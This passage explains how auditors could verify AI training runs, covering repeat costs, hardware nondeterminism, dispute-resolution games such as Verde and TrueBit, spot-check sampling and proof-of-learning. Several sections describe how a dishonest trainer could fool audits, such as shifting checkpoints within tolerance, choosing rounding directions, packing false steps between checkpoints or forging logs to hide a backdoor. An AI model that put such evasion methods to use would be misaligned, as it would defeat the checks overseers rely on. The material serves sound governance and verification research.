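Each operation costs more to repeat in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their theoretical speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. The same number of operations therefore costs about three times as much at the low ends of the two ranges and about twice as much at the high ends. Their appendix uses an even lower range for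 reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent.

Repeating this stage exactly is also harder. The scores may depend on a website, a software tool or another company's model that has since changed. The auditor could instead use the trainer's saved answers and scores, and repeat only the updates to the weights. That would take much less computation, but the auditor would have to trust that the model wrote those answers and that they earned those scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their first design, although they consider it increasingly important to leading models' abilities.

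If the audit has to cover abandoned runs, the cost rises much further. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that were never released. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 23 and 12 percent of their R&D compute spending.

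So repeating only the final runs would have added about 10 percent to OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024, while repeating everything would have doubled it. Repeating a final run is enough to show how a particular set of weights was produced. It can't establish how much compute the company used to develop the model, because even a perfect repeat reveals nothing about the failed attempts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count those attempts, since developers would otherwise move work into whatever the rules left out. They also want to count the training of "teacher" models, whose outputs help to train another model. For example, the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded its teacher, a more powerful model called R1.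 An auditor who repeated only the $6 million run would badly underestimate the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, even if every weight matched.

### An audit compared with a blockchain

Repeating a training run and repeating a block are the same kind of check, but they differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Public blockchain | Audit of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the work | Every full node | One auditor, or a few |
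| Added computation | N − 1 times the original | About 1 times the original per auditor |
| Size of one job | Seconds on a modest computer | Months on thousands of chips |
| Who did the original work | Anyone, often under no name | A known company |
| Response to a false result | Every honest node rejects it at once | Penalties, possibly much later |
| Data | Public | Mostly confidential |

The total cost depends mostly on how many parties repeat the run. With one auditor, it is about twice the cost of the original run. If five governments each insisted on their own repeat, it would be about six times. If 10,000 parties each repeated a $100 million run, as blockchain nodes each repeat the computation in a block, they would spend $1 trillion. Nobody proposes that for an audit, so audits avoid the mass repetition that keeps a blockchain's capacity small.

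But repeating a training run even once takes a huge amount of computation. If 10,000 Ethereum nodes each spent two seconds executing every block, they would use about 15 million machine-hours a year, mostly on computers far slower than an H100. One repeat of Llama, a model from 2024, takes at least 26 million H100-hours, so checking it this way would take more computation than a year of Ethereum's redundant execution.

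Slow nodes limit a blockchain's speed, but an AI trainer can carry on at full speed while an auditor with too few chips falls behind. Unless a rule makes the trainer wait for the audit result before releasing the model, a shortage of auditing capacity means that some runs go unchecked.

That may be tolerable if the trainer has a lot to lose. Shavit assumes a trainer that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, and points out that governments can bring civil and criminal penalties against companies they catch. Suppose a regulator repeats one run in ten, chosen at random after training ends. Cheating doesn't pay on average if the penalty is more than ten times the gain, and the repeats add only about 10 percent to the industry's bill for those runs. (Repeating only part of each run is another way to save, which a later section covers.)

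Checks on a blockchain can't wait like this, since a forger may be anonymous and will soon have spent the forged money. Disputes between countries fall in between. The cheat is known, but nobody can fine a government, so the only threat is that the other side will stop honoring the agreement.

The audit's main disadvantage is that the training data is confidential, so only people the trainer admits can repeat the run, whereas anyone can download Ethereum's transactions and check them. Much of the audit's saving over a blockchain comes from having to convince far fewer people. Everyone else has to trust the auditor. A salaried auditor has less reason to skip the work than a miner facing the verifier's dilemma, but the public can't directly check whether the auditor did it properly.

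### Where a full repeat is affordable

These difficulties mostly disappear for small models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At Llama's speed and $2 an hour, that takes about 417 chip-hours, or a little over two days on eight H100s, and costs about $830. A small team will probably use its chips less efficiently and might pay twice as much. Even with the reproducible software described earlier, which slowed training by around 60 percent for a model of this size, verification would add only about $1,800.

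Repeating the training of a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $117,000, and 256 chips could do it in under ten days. The cost is high for a university department, but a research funder with reason to doubt a result could afford it.

At these prices, a full repeat has advantages over cheaper checks. It leaves no unchecked step where a trainer could hide a few batches of forbidden data. It doesn't need checkpoints, because the auditor can start from the original seed and compare only the final weights. It also tests the training record, because a missing setting or an undocumented change partway through will usually make the two runs diverge. If the data is public, any laboratory can repeat the run without the trainer's permission.

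Repeating a whole run could also be worthwhile for somewhat larger models when a regulator has a specific suspicion. At 10²⁵ operations, around the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the same calculation gives a cost of about $14 million. A national regulator could pay that in a few serious cases, but not for every model it oversees.

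## How are two runs compared and disputes settled?

The estimates for a full repeat assumed that an honest auditor would get exactly the trainer's result. On ordinary AI hardware, that assumption often fails. Two honest runs with the same code, data and seed can end with different weights, and a difference of one bit changes the whole hash. An auditor who compares hashes can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an honest run or a false claim.

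### Why honest repeats differ

AI chips store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Take a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

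(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. At this size, FP16 can only hold multiples of 32, so the chip rounds the sum back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

A neural network's matrix multiplications consist of long sums, so there are many chances for the order of addition to change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, but the program produced 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

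The order of addition depends partly on the type of chip. Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's contain circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply small blocks of numbers. Badash and colleagues found that the A100's Tensor Cores add the running total and the first eight of 16 products, then add the other eight. The newer H100 adds all 16 at once, with one more bit of precision. The same sum can therefore round differently on the two chips. In another of their examples, a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002 gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S.

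Parallel scheduling can also change the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among its cores, and chips with different numbers of cores split it differently. Some kernels (the small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU) add each core's result to the total as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on which core finishes first, so it can change between two runs on the same chip.

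According to Thinking Machines Lab, this race between cores hardly ever affects a language model's forward pass. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. But a common kernel for the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Training can therefore vary from run to run even when inference would not.

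Inference results also vary with batch size. A server processes requests in batches, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS, the group behind a popular program for running language models, measured this effect in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In 50 trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, one prompt gave three or four different outputs as the batch size changed. In a harder test with longer prompts, the number reached 18. An auditor who repeats a single request on an idle machine may therefore get a different answer from the one the user received.

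These differences start in the last digits and then grow. When a model writes text, a tiny change can switch its choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and every later token is then computed from a different text. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences build up.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) measured this build-up on three types of Nvidia GPU by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. All runs used the same software and seeds, with every available deterministic setting turned on. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from runs on different types moved further apart as training went on.

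### Exact matches on one type of chip

The remedy with the lowest overhead is for both parties to use the same type of chip and replace any kernel whose order of addition can vary. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues achieved the low overhead mentioned earlier this way. It rose with the length of the training sequences, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 3.9 percent at 4,096 and 8.2 percent at 8,192. Most of the added time came from the backward pass of attention, where the cores must add their partial results in a fixed order. Matrix multiplications added about 0.8 percent, and communication between the chips added almost nothing.

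Those tests did not cover tensor parallelism, the hard case described earlier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the best existing deterministic setting for it could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step. They think the actual slowdown may be small, since chips can often calculate while they wait for data, but nobody has yet measured it over a whole training step. They propose a kernel written for exactly eight chips, which would always add the chips' partial results in the same order.

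For inference, the kernels must also split each sum the same way whatever the batch size, which leaves some cores idle when a batch is small. In a test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with such kernels, a slowdown of about 62 percent. LMSYS built on that code and reduced the average slowdown to 34 percent, with a range of 24 to 46 percent. Each of its consistency tests then gave only one distinct output.

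A provider has to accept this slowdown on every request, since it doesn't know which ones an auditor will check. In the cost formula, d is about 0.34, well above the 20 percent that Shavit thought trainers would resist. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research, and hopes to get the slowdown below 20 percent.

Using the same software, LMSYS and the developers of a training program called slime ran reinforcement learning twice on the 8-billion-parameter model and got identical training curves. This removes the numerical obstacle to repeating the stage, at least for a small model, but websites and tools that have since changed remain a problem. When LMSYS published its results, the deterministic mode didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models. It also needed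 more work before it could split a layer among more than two chips.

### Exact matches on different chips

An auditor may not own the trainer's type of chip, especially years after the run. RepOps, a software library that Arun and colleagues wrote, gives the same bits on different GPUs. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps calculates many entries in parallel, because they don't affect one another, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. Any two chips that follow the same arithmetic standard then round identically at every addition.

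The price is that cores can't share the work of a long sum. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the standard software and measured these slowdowns:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
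| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Operations on large matrices slow down less than those on small ones, because large matrices have enough entries to keep all the cores busy. That helps explain why the small DistilBERT model slowed down so much in training. But the 8-billion-weight model had a higher overhead than the 1-billion-weight one, so these results don't show that overhead keeps falling as models grow.

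RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per party, so it can't be used for a run like Llama 405B's. Large developers train mostly in 16-bit formats, which let them use Tensor Cores. Badash and colleagues say these are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's ordinary cores for some calculations. A trainer that went back to 32-bit arithmetic to use RepOps would lose much of that speed, and the table doesn't include this loss.

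Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add in its own order and remove the differences afterwards. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. The order of addition affects only the last digits of a 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, a trainer with 2.4999 would get 2 and an auditor with 2.5001 would get 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way, in this case down to 2.

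The auditor can't copy every rounding decision, though. A trainer with 2.0001 also rounds down to 2, but an auditor with 1.9999 who copied that direction would get 1. So the trainer logs a direction only when its result is close enough to a rounding boundary, and otherwise logs "ignore".

With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical weights for both models. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs for GPT-2 came to about 20 megabytes per step, even after compression. One pass through its 1.1 million tokens of training text takes about 2,150 steps and produces 43 gigabytes of logs, while the model's weights fill less than half a gigabyte. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions at each step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

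A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the log. If n results lie near a rounding boundary, it could choose which way to round each one and so pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models, all of which would come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences changed a model much less than shuffling the training data did, so they doubt that a trainer could plant a particular backdoor this way. They leave open what else it could achieve. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the errors stay within the extra digits.

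Hawkeye has the auditor, rather than the trainer, do the extra work of making the results match. Badash and colleagues ran carefully chosen numbers through Nvidia's Tensor Cores and used the outputs to work out how the circuits order and round their additions. They wrote a program that does the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor (CPU), and its results matched the GPU's bit for bit on 100,000 random products of small matrices. The trainer can keep its normal kernels, as long as they always add in the same order, and the auditor only has to know which GPU the trainer used.

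But the CPU is extremely slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 running at the speed reached in Llama's training would need about a third of a millisecond, so the overhead factor h is around 140,000. A check this slow is practical for one multiplication but not for a training run, although Badash and colleagues say an auditor can tolerate it because it needs to be done only once. They also haven't yet built their program into a complete model, and attention would need more reverse engineering. For now, Hawkeye is best suited to checking a single matrix product, which is often all the referee in a dispute has to do.

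### The trouble with near matches

An auditor could avoid these overheads by accepting any result close enough to the trainer's. Each side could then use its fastest kernels on whatever chips it had. This would still expose a trainer that skipped most of the training, because its weights would be far from those the full training would produce.

A trainer can also cheat while staying within the tolerance. Suppose the auditor repeats a run in 1,000 stretches, starting each from the trainer's saved checkpoint, and accepts the next checkpoint if it lies within a distance ε of the auditor's result. The trainer can shift every checkpoint by slightly less than ε in a direction it chooses. Every stretch passes, because the auditor starts each one from weights that already include the earlier shifts. If later training doesn't undo the shifts, they could add up to almost 1,000ε. Ordinary rounding errors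 of the same size would point in random directions and mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 32ε.

A tighter tolerance limits how much a cheating trainer can change without being caught, but if it is too tight, honest trainers fail the check. The auditor has to set it wide enough for the pair of chips whose results differ most and for the longest stretch of training. A cheat whose own hardware produces smaller differences can use the rest of the tolerance to hide changes.

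Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers have already forged evidence that fooled a scheme based on comparing weights. Badash and colleagues make a similar point about inference checks that treat small differences as harmless. That assumption may hold for ordinary use, but nobody has shown that it holds against a provider trying to exploit it.

If two runs match only approximately, the parties also can't compare them using ordinary hashes, which show only whether two files are identical. They have to keep and exchange the weights themselves. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much space as their rounding logs. Some special hashes give similar values for similar inputs. Gensyn, which developed Verde, says in *Verde Verification System In Production* that such hashes can work for inference but would fail for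 training, where small differences grow into large ones.

Tolerance also makes disputes much harder to settle. If honest runs differ slightly from the first step onward, searching for the first point where two runs differ will usually find only a rounding difference.

### Halving the dispute

When honest runs match exactly, a mismatch proves that somebody is wrong but not who, because the auditor may be mistaken or lying. A court could settle the dispute by repeating the run itself, but if it had the hardware to do that, the auditor would have been unnecessary.

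In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how refereed delegation can settle such disputes as long as one party is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round of messages but covers a narrower class of programs.

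Suppose providers A and B each train the same model for a million steps from the same starting state, but report different final weights. The referee asks both for the hash of their training state at step 500,000. If the hashes differ, the referee looks for the disagreement in the first half of the run. Otherwise, it looks in the second half. It then asks for the hashes at the middle of that half, and so on.

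Each round halves the range of steps in dispute. Twenty rounds are enough for a million steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A and B might find that they agree on the state after step 583,201 but not after step 583,202. By then, each has sent 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A provider can't avoid detection by inventing hashes during the search. Whatever it answers, the two providers agree about the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about its end. The search therefore ends at a single step with an agreed input and a disputed output. Only one output can be right, so at least one provider has made a false claim.

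One training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, so the referee searches again inside the step. If the step consists of 10,000 operations, 14 more halvings narrow the dispute to one of them, perhaps a single matrix multiplication. The referee carries out that operation and sees who was right. If all the operations took equal work, the referee would have redone one ten-billionth of the run's computation.

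### Truebit's version for strangers

Teutsch and Reitwießner independently discovered much the same procedure, which they call the verification game, and made it the core of TrueBit. A solver posts an answer, a challenger disputes it, and Ethereum's nodes act as judges.

Messages on Ethereum are slow and cost money, so the game can use fewer, larger rounds. In each round, the solver divides the disputed stretch into c equal parts and posts a Merkle root for its state at the end of each part. The challenger names the first root it disputes. A program of t steps takes log t / log c rounds, so a million steps take 20 rounds if c is 2, six if c is 10 and three if c is 100. A player who misses a deadline loses, since a cheat could otherwise stall forever.

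At the end, the solver reveals only the small part of the state that the disputed step reads or changes, and keeps the rest of the computation private. Merkle proofs tie the revealed part to the roots already posted. The judges check these proofs and run the step. Either they catch the solver in an error, or the challenger pays for a false alarm.

For a matrix multiplication, the game can be very short. Suppose one entry of the result is 2×5 + 3×6 + 4×7, which is 56, and the solver claims 58. The challenger posts the running totals 0, 10, 28 and 56. The solver must point to a total that doesn't follow from the one before it. If the solver says the error is at 28, the judges calculate 10 + 3×6, get 28 and rule against the solver. The judges do only one multiplication and one addition, however long the sum is. With floating-point numbers, the players would also have to agree on the order of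 the additions.

### Verde's two searches

Verde adapts this method to neural networks, whose states are far larger than those of most programs. Hashing such a state after every step would take too long, so providers save a limited number of checkpoints during the run and recompute the states between them only if a dispute arises.

If the million-step run has 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, the providers send the referee all 100 hashes at once, which is simpler than halving because the hashes are so small. The referee finds the first mismatch, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both providers repeat those steps and record a hash after every hundredth one. The first mismatch among these hashes narrows the dispute to 100 steps, which they repeat with a hash after each to find the disputed step. Each provider repeats about 10,100 steps in total, or 1 percent of the run.

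Saving fewer checkpoints takes less storage, but the providers then have to repeat more of the run. With 20 checkpoints, they repeat just over 5 percent of it. For a model with 8 billion weights, Arun and colleagues estimate that storing the weights alone takes a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. Storing the optimizer's values as well brings the totals to about 1.9 and 9.6 terabytes.

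The search within the step uses a list of every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update. For each operation, the providers record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over these records serves as the checkpoint's hash, so a provider can't switch to different records after the referee has found the step. The referee then compares the two lists and asks both providers to reveal the contents of the first record that differs.

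What happens next depends on where the records differ:

- If they name different operations or connect them differently, the referee looks at the model's design, which the client supplied, and no calculation is necessary.
- If they give different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. A weight must come with a Merkle proof from the agreed checkpoint. An intermediate result must match the output of an earlier operation, which both providers have already accepted.
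- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs the operation.

Only the last case requires running any of the model's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that the operation needs about a hundredth of the memory and computation of a full step. The largest operation in most language models can be split further into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes, so a laptop could act as referee.

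With more than two providers, the referee can settle disagreements two at a time, and an honest provider will win every round. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result. If they all give the same false answer, no dispute arises. The providers should therefore be independent. Two companies that rent machines in the same data center could suffer the same fault, and two companies with the same owner could agree on a lie.

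The published measurements cover the speed of RepOps and the time hashing takes, but not a dispute over a long training run. Gensyn has since used both Verde and RepOps in Judge, a system in which AI models' verdicts settle prediction markets. Gensyn says they let others check those verdicts on different hardware. This mainly involves checking inference, which is a much smaller task than auditing the training of a leading model.

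Running the referee on Ethereum would take further work. Arun and colleagues point out that the virtual machine that runs Ethereum's programs has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so it can't directly repeat a neural network operation.

### The second run

The referee does very little computation, but the search can begin only after an honest party has run the whole computation and got a different result. Total compute therefore at least doubles, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge, even if every provider is honest and the referee never has to act. They expect the total to stay below ten times the original, including the slowdown from RepOps, while they estimate the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more.

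The doubling applies to each run that gets a second provider. Srivastava and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which the trainer works alone, recording the rounding log every time, and the client calls in an auditor to repeat the run only if the model behaves suspiciously. If clients challenged one run in 20, and the auditor's repeat cost 1.5 times the original, the repeats would add an average of 7.5 percent to the cost of a run. But a trainer could then get away with anything that doesn't arouse suspicion, such as a well-hidden backdoor.

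For a public audit, the main advantage over simply repeating the run is accountability. An auditor who accuses a trainer has to identify a particular operation, and any court or rival government with modest hardware can check that operation and detect a false accusation. But the procedure can't expose an auditor who wrongly approves a run unless another party has also repeated the run and objects. That party would also need access to the confidential data and weights.

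A large group of computers can also act as the referee. If 10,000 blockchain nodes each repeated one operation in ten billion, together they would add a millionth of the original computation, compared with 9,999 times the original if each repeated the whole run. Blockchain-style replication is practical here because it applies only to the disputed operation. Most of the extra computation comes from the single honest repeat of the full run.

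Gensyn also suggests having the second provider repeat only part of the training. The trainer would commit to its checkpoints, and the second provider would repeat one randomly chosen stretch between them. A false step anywhere else would go unnoticed, so Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job to deter cheating.

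## How much of a training run must an auditor repeat?

Under Gensyn's idea, the auditor repeats one random stretch, which is the smallest possible sample. How many stretches an auditor needs to repeat depends mostly on how many steps the trainer falsified. In a million-step run, an auditor who repeats 299 random steps has a 95 percent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1 percent of the run. To have the same chance of catching a trainer who falsified a single step, the auditor must repeat 950,000 steps.

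### Commit, then sample

Before training, the trainer commits to its code, settings and data. During the run it saves checkpoints, and at the end it publishes a Merkle root over all of them. Stretches of the run are drawn at random only after the root is published. For each stretch, the trainer opens its commitments to the batches and to the states at both ends, and the auditor repeats the steps in between.

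The trainer must not be able to predict which stretches of the run the auditor will repeat. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the auditor uses her own secret to select the stretches and announces them after the trainer has posted its hashes. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, would use a public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. The first number published after the trainer's commitment determines the selection, so neither side can influence it. The trainer must also be limited to one commitment, or it could make several and keep the one with the most favorable selection.

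*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking training in scientific work, describes a subtler leak. Suppose the auditor plans to check ten stretches and announces each choice during the run. After the tenth announcement, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it. The auditor should therefore either wait to announce any choices until the trainer has committed to the whole run, or decide on each stretch separately, always with the same probability, so that past choices reveal nothing about future ones.

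The stretches must also join up, or the trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model. *OVIG* stores a single sequence of states, in which each stretch starts from the state where the previous one ended. The first state must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. The auditor can always make these checks because they don't require repeating any of the training.

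### The chance of catching a false step

Let f be the share of steps that are false. A step drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f. The trainer escapes only if all s drawn steps are honest, which happens with probability (1 − f)ˢ, so:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ**

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − f)ˢ must be at most 0.05, so s must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). With f = 0.01, this gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 samples. The required number of samples is approximately 3/f.

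The number of samples needed does not depend on the length of the run. The 299 samples are 0.03 percent of a million-step run and 0.003 percent of a ten-million-step run. For a million-step run that cost $100 million, p in the cost formula is 0.0003 and h is about 1, so repeating the samples would cost about $30,000, plus the always-on overhead d.

This formula allows the auditor to draw the same step twice, which hardly matters when the samples are a tiny part of the run. Xia and colleagues give the exact version for draws without repeats. If k of the n steps are false, the chance that all s draws miss them is a product of s factors:

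(n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × (n − k − 2)/(n − 2) × …

With one false step, neighboring terms cancel and the product is 1 − s/n. The chance of detection is then s/n, which is simply the share of the run that the auditor repeats. For a million-step run, the exact formula gives:

| False steps | Steps to repeat for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 0.003% |
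| 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

A false step changes every state after it, but that doesn't make it easier to find. The auditor starts each check of a later step from the state the trainer committed to, which already contains the change. As Xia and colleagues explain, the later steps can all be correct calculations from an altered starting point, in which case only the false step fails its check.

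Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who cheats to save money. Skipping 10 percent of the training saves about 10 percent of the cost, and 29 samples will probably expose it. Sampling works badly against a trainer who needs only a few false steps, for example to plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research showing that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad examples. If these fit into a few batches, those batches make up a smaller share of a longer run, so samples are less likely to include them, and repeating most of the run costs more.

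Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. Their simulated forger skipped the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training and committed its last genuine checkpoint for every skipped step. The auditor checked ten stretches of 50 steps each. With 10 percent of the training skipped, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of forgeries should pass, and 31 to 49 percent did, depending on the type of network. With 30 percent skipped, the predicted maximum was 3 percent, and 2 to 4 percent passed. With 50 percent skipped, it was 0.1 percent, and none passed. The 49 percent figure came from a sample of 45 runs and was mostly due to bad luck in which stretches the auditor drew.

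The forger had also filled the gaps in its training log with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Three statistical detectors given only the log did little better than chance at telling forged runs from honest ones. The auditor had to repeat some of the computation to tell them apart.

### The price of storing checkpoints

To repeat a stretch of training, the auditor needs the full training state at its start. For Llama 3.1 405B, at the 12 bytes per weight used earlier, this state takes up 4.86 terabytes. The checkpoint must also hold a few small items, such as the state of the random-number generator and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Xia and colleagues warn that leaving out any of these can change the steps that follow.

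Saving this state after each of a million steps would take 4.86 exabytes, or nearly five million terabytes. A trainer will save it far less often, and the auditor must then repeat a whole stretch to check any step in it. The trainer also knows where the checkpoints are, so it can pack its false steps into as few stretches as possible. The following table shows what this does to an audit of a million-step run with 10,000 false steps, again for a 95 percent chance of detection:

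| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Stretches to repeat | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 exabytes | 299 of 1,000,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 486 petabytes | 298 of 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 49 petabytes | 294 of 10,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.9 petabytes | 258 of 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 486 terabytes | 95 of 100 | 95% |

The trainer falsifies 1 percent of the steps in every row. With 100 checkpoints, all the false steps fit between two consecutive checkpoints, and the auditor must again repeat 95 percent of the run. Verde can use so few checkpoints because a second provider has already repeated the whole run, and all that remains is to find where the results diverge.

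Nguyen and colleagues save storage by drawing part of the sample after each epoch, or pass through the data. The trainer commits to that epoch's checkpoints, learns which stretches the auditor will check, and deletes the checkpoints not needed for them. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. For the reason given earlier, it is safe only if the auditor decides independently whether to check each stretch.

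Another option is to publish a hash of every state but keep only some states in full. The auditor then starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and trains forward to the chosen step. Liu and Sharma give a formula for the time this takes. Suppose saving a state costs γ, repeating a step costs ε, the auditor checks a share p of the steps, and the trainer saves every m steps. The average cost per training step is

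γ/m + ½·ε·p·(m − 1)

The first term is the cost of saving and the second is the cost of the extra steps needed to reach the chosen one. The total is lowest when m = √(2γ/εp). If saving a state takes as long as a training step and the auditor checks 1 percent of the steps, the best interval is about 14 steps, at a cost of around 14 percent of the training time. Saving after every step would double the training time. If the auditor checks only 0.03 percent, the interval rises to about 82 steps and the cost falls to 2.4 percent. (This counts time and not disk space, which may force the trainer to save less often.)

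Storage is a much smaller problem when training changes only part of a model. *OVIG* considers a million steps of fine-tuning on 24.9 million weights of a 4-billion-weight model, with an optimizer that stores no extra values. Keeping every state would take 90.6 tebibytes (about 100 terabytes), but keeping one state in every 2,000 takes 46.5 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop. A single checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 100 times as much space as all of those saved states together.

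### Proof-of-learning and its successors

Jia and colleagues applied this kind of spot check to neural networks in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who owned a model. The real owner could show a log of the training, with checkpoints and the data used between them, while a thief would have only the final weights. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random and then, for each epoch, repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most. A stretch passes if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that passing shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible.

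Other researchers soon found ways to forge such logs with less computation than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues summarize the main weaknesses. A forger could choose convenient starting weights, or craft data that seemed to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. A forger could also falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and expect to go undetected, because the verifier could repeat the training between only a few of them. In 2023, Fang and all seven researchers who had proposed the method published a critique called *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

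Another drawback of checking the largest changes is that a forger who knows the rule can keep its false changes small. Choosing steps at random avoids this but makes no use of helpful clues. Xia and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their auditor ranks the steps by how unusual the reported losses and weight changes are, makes most of its checks in the top 15 percent, and chooses steps for the remaining checks at random.

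They tested this on 100 steps of fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-weight model. When the trainer used four times the declared learning rate at five steps, 12 guided checks gave the same 90 percent chance of detection as 37 random ones, and the audit took 49 percent less time. When the trainer skipped five updates, none of the five ranked in the top group, and the guided audit needed 46 checks and took 38 percent longer than the random one. The researchers set these numbers knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The trainer also writes the reports that guide the auditor, so it can try to make its false steps look ordinary.

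Shavit adapted proof-of-learning to regulation in 2023. A model thief gains nothing by using more compute than honest training would take, but a developer hiding a forbidden run might willingly use twice as much. The developer can also use the true record to write a false one. Shavit therefore set a harder goal, that the auditor be able to tell whether the developer has reported the original record of the run. He left open how to do this efficiently and with proven security.

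Shavit's proposal also samples chips. At random moments, each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips and ask the owner for a training record that explains each hash. The same reasoning gives the number of visits, with f now the share of chips that took part in a forbidden run and hold evidence of it. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, he calculates that inspectors would need about 770 inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

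For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10²⁵-operation run would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. As with training steps, sampling needs far more checks to catch small violations than large ones.

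### A cheap test for every stretch

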